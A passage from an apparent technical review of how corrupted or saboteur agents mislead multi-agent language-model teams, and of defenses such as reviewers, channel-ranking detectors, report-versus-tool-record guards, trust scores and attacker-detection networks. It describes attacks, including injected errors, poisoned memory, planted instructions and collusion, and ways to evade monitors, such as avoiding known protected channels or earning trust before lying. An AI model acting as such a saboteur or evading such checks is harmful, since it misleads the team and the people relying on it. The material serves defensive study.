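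Here k is the number of neighbors, τ is each neighbor's expected exposure to the claim before the sender drops it, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim and passes it on. The claim tends to die out if R is below 1 and can spread through the team if R is above 1. The table uses the paper's example of 32 agents with τ = 0.12.

| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | R with 16 neighbors | Numbers of neighbors that meet both conditions |
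|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

With skeptical agents, even a complete network is acceptable. With credulous ones, any network dense enough for reliable majorities also lets errors multiply.

The boundary at R = 1 is less sharp in a small team. Niu and colleagues simulated each case 500 times and counted an outbreak when at least seven of the 32 agents repeated the claim. For q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbors (R = 0.64) and in 19.6% when each had 30 (R = 1.20).

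All this assumes that adding a neighbor adds messages, as in a debate where every answer goes to everyone. A team whose members can each hold only a few conversations is closer to a case in which each agent divides a fixed total exposure b among its k neighbors. Each neighbor then receives b/k, so R = q × (b/k) × k = qb, which doesn't depend on the number of links. In simulations with fixed total exposure, the frequency of outbreaks still varied with the number of links, from 15.8% to 28.2% for q = 2/3, because R describes only the start of the spread.

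Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and each false report from a peer was labeled 80% reliable. One agent started with the false answer.

| Neighbors per agent | Neighbors converted by the first agent | Other agents converted by the end (12 questions) |
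|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

In all 420 decisions, the agents believed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Two of the six private sources were rated below the false answer's 80%, so a third of the exposed neighbors adopted that answer at every density. The result confirms that the number of agents misled grows in proportion to the number exposed, but it is weak evidence of how easily agents persuade each other when reliability isn't stated.

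The two conditions also omit parts of a real debate. The value of q stays the same however many honest neighbors contradict the claim, although in a dense network their objections may stop it. Shared mistakes, like those Li and Hai measured, would raise the minimum of 16 neighbors or put the 90% target out of reach. A saboteur also never drops its claim, so its neighbors hear it for longer than they would hear an honest mistake.

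### The classical rule of three times the traitors plus one

Computer scientists studied groups with treacherous members long before language models. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. The generals can relay messages, but because the messages are unsigned, a traitor can misreport what it received.

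With f traitors, a solution exists only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. The group therefore needs at least four members to withstand one traitor and seven to withstand two.

Three generals are too few because a loyal lieutenant can't always tell which of the other two is the traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander might be loyal, Lieutenant 1 must follow the order it received directly. Lieutenant 2 must do the same, for the same reason. A treacherous commander can then send "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other, and the two loyal lieutenants will do different things.

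Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what it received and then takes the majority of the three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If signatures can't be forged, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors.

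The rule guarantees less for language-model agents than it seems to. Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals follow the procedure exactly, whatever the traitors write. A language-model agent may instead accept the traitor's argument and start defending it. If the saboteur in a team of four persuades one other member, two members now promote the falsehood, and a team needs seven members to cope with two traitors. A designer would have to count everyone the saboteur might persuade, and that number is not known in advance.

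Agreement also doesn't guarantee a right answer, because honest agents can follow the procedure perfectly, ignore the traitor and still all make the same mistake. Lamport and colleagues leave open what makes a plan bad. They note that when loyal generals vote, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, but this doesn't protect against a mistake that the loyal generals share.

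In another respect, the rule is stricter than many agent teams need, because it covers corrupted members that send different messages to different members. No agent can do that if they all read one shared transcript and ordinary software counts the votes. The team then needs only a majority of honest agents that are right and stay right, so a team of three can withstand one corrupted member.

### Whether language-model agents agree at all

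In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a task with no right answer. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. Every agent saw every proposal, and a run ended early if two thirds of the agents voted to stop.

Without any corrupted member, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, while those running on the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.8% of the time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious, when none were, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

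Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four corrupted agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one corrupted agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result. Under the classical rule, eight honest agents are enough to reach agreement despite up to three corrupted ones. The corrupted agents in this experiment were also weaker than those in the classical problem, because they had to send everyone the same message.

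The design of the task probably accounts for some of the deadlocks. The two-thirds threshold counted the corrupted agents too, so with three or four of them, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. The honest agents were also told that all agents must propose the same number to win. An agent that took this literally would keep waiting for a corrupted agent to agree.

A deadlock is sometimes less harmful than a wrong decision. If the refund team can't agree, the customer waits or a person takes over, but a team that agrees on a false purchase date pays the refund.

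In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tried to restore agreement in a similar game with a method from classical computing. Fifteen honest agents, running on the very small model Llama-3.2-3B, had to end on the same number between 0 and 50. There was no vote to stop. Before each round, a filter removed the f highest and f lowest proposals, where f was the number of corrupted agents. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in one set of ten runs per condition.

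| Corrupted agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | Not used |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

The classical rule allows for up to seven traitors alongside fifteen honest members, but the unfiltered groups failed with far fewer. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable procedure exists, not that any group of agents will follow one.

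The filter may work partly by making the task easier, since agents that see only a narrow band of middle values have less to disagree about. In another test, with no corrupted agents, Anand and Pappas removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%.

The attackers were also easy to filter out, because they were instructed to propose numbers near 0 or 50, the values the filter discards. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker proposing numbers within the honest range could get past it. This kind of filter could suit a team that estimates a price or a delivery date, but not one that chooses between "approve" and "refuse", which have no highest and lowest values to remove.

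## Which added checks reduce the damage, and what do they cost?

In the most successful test, a chain with a corrupted coder recovered almost all of its lost score when every agent could dispute what it received and an extra agent reviewed all the messages. A later test of the same two remedies gave much less encouraging results, and reviewing every message adds a lot of work. Other methods check only selected channels, compare a worker's report with its tool records, or try to identify the corrupted agent and reduce its influence.

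### Letting every agent object, or adding a reviewer

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on Self-collaboration, the chain of analyst, coder and tester. The Challenger adds a warning to each agent's prompt that a malicious member is taking part, along with an instruction to label the message it has received "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, reads the conversation so far and rewrites any message that seems to contain an error.

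The table gives the chain's programming scores with GPT-3.5.

| Corruption of the coder | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten prompt (AutoTransform) | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors put into messages (AutoInject) | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The study's best-known figure for these remedies, a recovery of 96.4%, is the share of the lost score that both together restored after the prompt was rewritten:

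recovery = (75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%

With a corrupted coder, the team wrote 54 fewer correct programs on the 164 problems, and the remedies restored 52. When errors were put into messages, the remedies recovered 93.2% of the loss.

Using one remedy often worked nearly as well as using both. Teams with only the Inspector solved just one problem fewer against the rewritten prompt than teams with both remedies. Against injected errors, teams with only the Challenger solved seven more problems than teams with only the Inspector. Huang and colleagues do not conclude which remedy suits which kind of corruption.

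Both remedies do more than add checks. The Challenger also warns the honest agents that a colleague is faulty, which they did not know in the runs without a remedy. In the clean runs, where this warning was false, it lowered scores by less than two points. The Inspector can rewrite code, so it also gives the chain a second coder, which the chain seemed to lack in the comparison with debating teams.

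*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retested both remedies, along with two methods that try to find the attacker. Agents exchanged answers over randomly drawn networks while some members attacked through misleading prompts, malicious tools or poisoned memory. The table gives the percentage of agents with a wrong or harmful response after three rounds, as an unweighted average over five tests.

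| Check | GPT-4o-mini teams | Qwen3-235B teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| Challenger | 32.0 | 42.2 |
| Inspector | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| INFA-Guard | 10.6 | 9.8 |

The Challenger did not help the Qwen teams, and the Inspector helped them only a little. These attackers argue for false answers instead of writing faulty code, as they did in the programming chain, and a claimed fact is often harder to check than a program.

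Zhou and colleagues also measured the cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that providers usually charge for. The Inspector's own reading added 227% to the tokens the agents read, and its writing added 75% to the tokens they wrote. The Challenger added 52% to reading and 8% to writing.

### Ranking the channels before an attack

A developer who can't afford to check every message has to choose which channels to watch. MESA, the method that Li and colleagues propose, scores each channel on eight measures. Six come from the team's layout:

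- how many of the shortest routes between agents use the channel;
- how long a detour a message would need without it;
- whether any detour exists;
- how many channels the better connected of its two agents has;
- how many channels leave the sender;
- how many channels reach the receiver.

The score rises with the first three measures. It falls with the last three, because well-connected agents have more chances to compare messages. The other two measures are how much accuracy falls, in test runs without an attack, when the channel is missing and when it carries only filler.

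MESA converts each measure into a rank from 0 to 1 within the team, reverses the ranks for the three protective measures, and takes the average:

MESA(e) = (1/8) Σ r(e)

Here r(e) is channel e's rank on one measure. Suppose a team has three channels, and filler lowers accuracy by 40, 10 and 5 points respectively. The ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0, and they would be the same if the drops were 40, 39 and 5. Equal weights are crude, but weights fitted to real attack results did no better on topologies and models left out of the fitting, so the developer doesn't need a record of past attacks.

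The method needs two test runs for each channel and task. With 20 tasks, a chain with four channels needs 160 runs and a mesh with twenty channels needs 800. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the ranking whenever part of the system changes.

They then put a detector on the chosen channels of their customer-service team. The detector compares each message with the receiver's evidence from other sources. If the detector flags a message, the software replaces that message with a neutral placeholder and reruns the rest of the task. The results cover two models in five topologies, excluding the mesh.

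| Channels checked | Attacks prevented | Clean accuracy | Detector calls | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 | 1,637 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 | 1,169 |
| 40%, chosen by MESA | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 | 2,316 |
| 40%, chosen at random | 21.6% | 94.7% | 5,944 | 1,985 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 | 3,897 |

Checking a fifth of the channels prevented nearly as many attacks as checking all of them and used less than a quarter of the calls. But even a detector on every channel missed two thirds of the attacks, so better placement can't improve the result much further. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 21.0% to 44.2% for MESA's placement and 0.1% to 29.4% for random placement.

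The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages wherever it was placed. A false alarm does more harm on a channel the team relies on, which probably explains why MESA's placement lowered clean accuracy by about four points compared with random placement. "Clean accuracy" here probably means the share of normally correct tasks that stayed correct, because no pair of the study's models averaged above 95% in these topologies without a detector.

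The benefit depends on how the team is arranged and how it shares information. In a test limited to channels that an outsider could plausibly influence, protecting the highest-scoring channels cut the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the star and from 5% to 3% in the chain. It made no difference in the ring, the hybrid or the mesh. In the programming team, where every agent has the full task description, the channels MESA chose covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than randomly chosen channels.

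Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the ranking. The defender protected two channels and the attacker tampered with three. Attackers who chose the highest-ranked channels succeeded 7% to 20% of the time, depending on the topology. Attackers who also knew which two channels were protected avoided them and succeeded up to 97% of the time.

Varying the protected channels helped somewhat. Averaged over the chain, ring and star, protecting two of the top four channels, chosen at random for each run, lowered the fully informed attacker's success from 58.3% to 47.8% but raised the less informed attacker's from 9.2% to 12.8%.

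### Comparing a report with the work behind it

IntegrityGuard, a check by Rahman and colleagues, sits between each specialist and the orchestrator in their simulated finance team. It is a language model that reads the specialist's assigned task, the tools it used, what those tools returned, and its final report. It blocks the report in three cases:

- the specialist has switched to a different subject, such as another customer's account;
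- the report contradicts the tool results;
- the specialist has obeyed instructions planted in the material it read.

If the specialist has already pointed out the problem itself, the report goes through.

The table shows the effect with one corrupted specialist. Each row covers 50 requests that triggered the corruption and 50 harmless ones.

| Corrupted specialist | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, with guard | Harmless requests handled normally, with guard |
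|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 44% | 6% | 78% |
| Risk assessor | 88% | 50% | 56% |
| Customer service | 42% | 20% | 68% |
| Average | 58% | 25% | 67% |

Without the guard, the team handled all the harmless requests normally, so the guard disrupted about a third of them. This is a serious drawback if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100 triggers the corruption. At the average rates, for about every 300 requests, the guard would stop one attack and disrupt nearly 100 harmless requests.

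Token costs rose by 80% on average. Average running time fell by about 6%, possibly because blocked requests ended early.

The guard was least effective when the risk assessor was corrupted, possibly because a lowered risk rating can look like a matter of judgment, while a changed account number contradicts the record. In this case, attacks succeeded less often (36%) against LlamaFirewall, an open-source guard that mainly scans for injected instructions, and it disrupted fewer harmless requests. With 50 requests of each kind, the difference in attack success could be due to chance.

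IntegrityGuard did much better when several specialists colluded, cutting attack success from 69% to 12%, although the team handled only 60% of harmless requests normally. The guard needs only an agent that leaves a record of its work, but Rahman and colleagues tested it only in this hierarchy, so it is unclear how well it would work in a chain or a flat team.

### Giving less weight to agents with a poor record

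Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner score each agent on questions with known answers. The score depends only on the answers the agent gives before any discussion. The software attaches the score to every message the agent sends, and the receiving agents have instructions to follow trusted peers instead of the majority.

The researchers compared three versions. In the first, each agent answers ten warm-up questions and gets a fixed score equal to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a score of 0.64. In the second, all agents start at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The third combines the warm-up with the later updates.

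The attacker in the table argues for a wrong answer in teams of debating equals. The averages are unweighted and cover five models.

| Attacker's behavior | Trust scores | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | None | 22% | 9–49% |
| Always wrong | Updated during the task | 12% | 2–35% |
| Always wrong | Fixed after the warm-up | 7% | 2–21% |
| Correct during the warm-up | Fixed after the warm-up | 73% | 46–95% |
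| Correct during the warm-up | Warm-up, then updates | 22% | 8–36% |

Fixed scores worked best against the naive attacker, but they made an attacker that knew about the warm-up more successful. That attacker earned a high score, and the honest agents then followed it as instructed. Updating the scores lowered its average success rate to 22%, the same as with no scores. For three of the five models, the attack still succeeded more often than it did without a defense.

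A different attacker might also defeat the updates by answering correctly alone and lying once the discussion begins. The owner scores only the first answer, so the agent would keep its good reputation. Abedini and colleagues did not test this, but they do mention an attacker that wants to change only certain decisions, which the test questions might not cover.

The published results average over attackers at the hub, at a leaf and in a complete network, so they do not show whether trust scores help against a corrupted hub. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula suggests that the scores would help in that case only if a low score for the hub made the leaves rely more on their own views.

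The scoring needs few extra model calls, since it adds only the warm-up questions and a few more words in each message. The harder part may be finding test cases with reliable answers. The refund team, for example, would need requests that a person has already decided correctly. Honest agents that often make mistakes also lose influence, which is useful unless one of them is the only source of a needed fact.

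### Finding the attacker from the pattern of messages

G-Safeguard (2025) treats the conversation as a graph, uses a neural network to find agents whose messages look abnormal, and cuts their communication channels. Zhou and colleagues' INFA-Guard builds on this by distinguishing attackers from "infected" agents, meaning honest ones that an attacker has persuaded.

INFA-Guard converts each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each agent, its neural network takes as input the list for the latest message, how it differs from the previous one, the average of the agent's lists so far and the lists from neighboring agents. It then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.

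The software also uses the team's layout, because an infected agent must have received the falsehood from a neighbor. If the network flags an agent as infected but none of its neighbors looks suspicious, the software either clears the agent or also flags its most suspicious neighbor.

INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses GPT-4o to rewrite the answers of infected agents. To test whether infected agents matter, Zhou and colleagues let the attackers act in only one round and then neutralized them. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher in the memory test and 30% higher in the tool test when the infected agents went untreated than when the guard treated them too.

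INFA-Guard lowered the average attack success rate by 33 percentage points, from about 43% without a guard to about 10%. The paper's abstract calls this a 33% reduction, but INFA-Guard removed roughly three quarters of the successful attacks. Its lead over G-Safeguard is smaller and less certain. On commonsense questions with GPT-4o-mini, the majority was right 76.7% of the time with INFA-Guard and 68.3% with G-Safeguard. Most of the published percentages fit a test set of 60 questions, which would make this a difference of five questions.

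GPT-4o may also account for part of that lead. It is instructed to remove malicious content and give the correct answer, and it is a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects. G-Safeguard has no such model. A fairer comparison would let both methods rewrite answers.

Zhou and colleagues report only the average of their results for the chain, tree and star, so it is unclear which arrangement benefits most. On average, the attack success rate was at least 3% lower with INFA-Guard than with the other methods, and 8% lower than with G-Safeguard in the memory test. INFA-Guard also worked in larger teams without retraining, reducing the attack success rate after three rounds from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50.

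INFA-Guard increased the text the agents read by 7.2% and the text they wrote by 9.3%. G-Safeguard added no text because its detector is not a language model. Both need examples of attacks for training, and INFA-Guard can act only after observing one round of messages. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often INFA-Guard replaces or corrects an honest agent in a team with no attacker, which a developer would need to know before using it.

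### The checker is another member to corrupt

None of these experiments corrupted the checker itself. Each design gives the checker different powers, so the possible damage differs too.

| Check | What has to be trustworthy | Tested against an attacker who knows of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Enough of the agents to object when they should | No |
| Inspector | The Inspector | No |
| MESA with a detector | The detector and the test runs used for the ranking | Yes |
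| IntegrityGuard | The guard and the tool records | No |
| Trust scores | The system's owner and the answer key | Yes |
| G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard | The detector, its training data and, for INFA-Guard, GPT-4o | Not by Zhou and colleagues |

Of these checks, the Inspector would probably be the most dangerous if corrupted, because it can rewrite every message in the system. In a chain, it would have more control than any of the original agents. IntegrityGuard can only block a report or let it through, so a corrupted one could stop valid transfers or ignore fraud but could not change a transfer's account number. With the Challenger, no single agent reviews everything, although a corrupted member could still label honest work "unsafe".

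The Challenger and Inspector faced attacks from a tool that rewrote the coder's prompt and had instructions to keep errors subtle because guards would be watching. But the tool had no information about how either remedy worked, so the 96.4% recovery is weak evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who had that information.

### Which check would catch a false purchase date?

Most of these checks need a second source for the disputed fact. If the refund team's database agent reports 20 days instead of 40, the detector that Li and colleagues used can't check the number unless the customer also mentioned the date. The Challenger and the Inspector have the same limitation. A low trust score would warn the supervisor but wouldn't supply the right date.

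Removing the database agent would leave the team unable to open the order. INFA-Guard replaces an agent with a copy of another, including that other agent's role, memory and tools, so the team might end up with two policy agents and no access to its records.

IntegrityGuard fits this case best because it reads both what the database returned and what the agent reported. It would probably detect that the record gives 40 days. It would still miss a date that someone had altered in the record.
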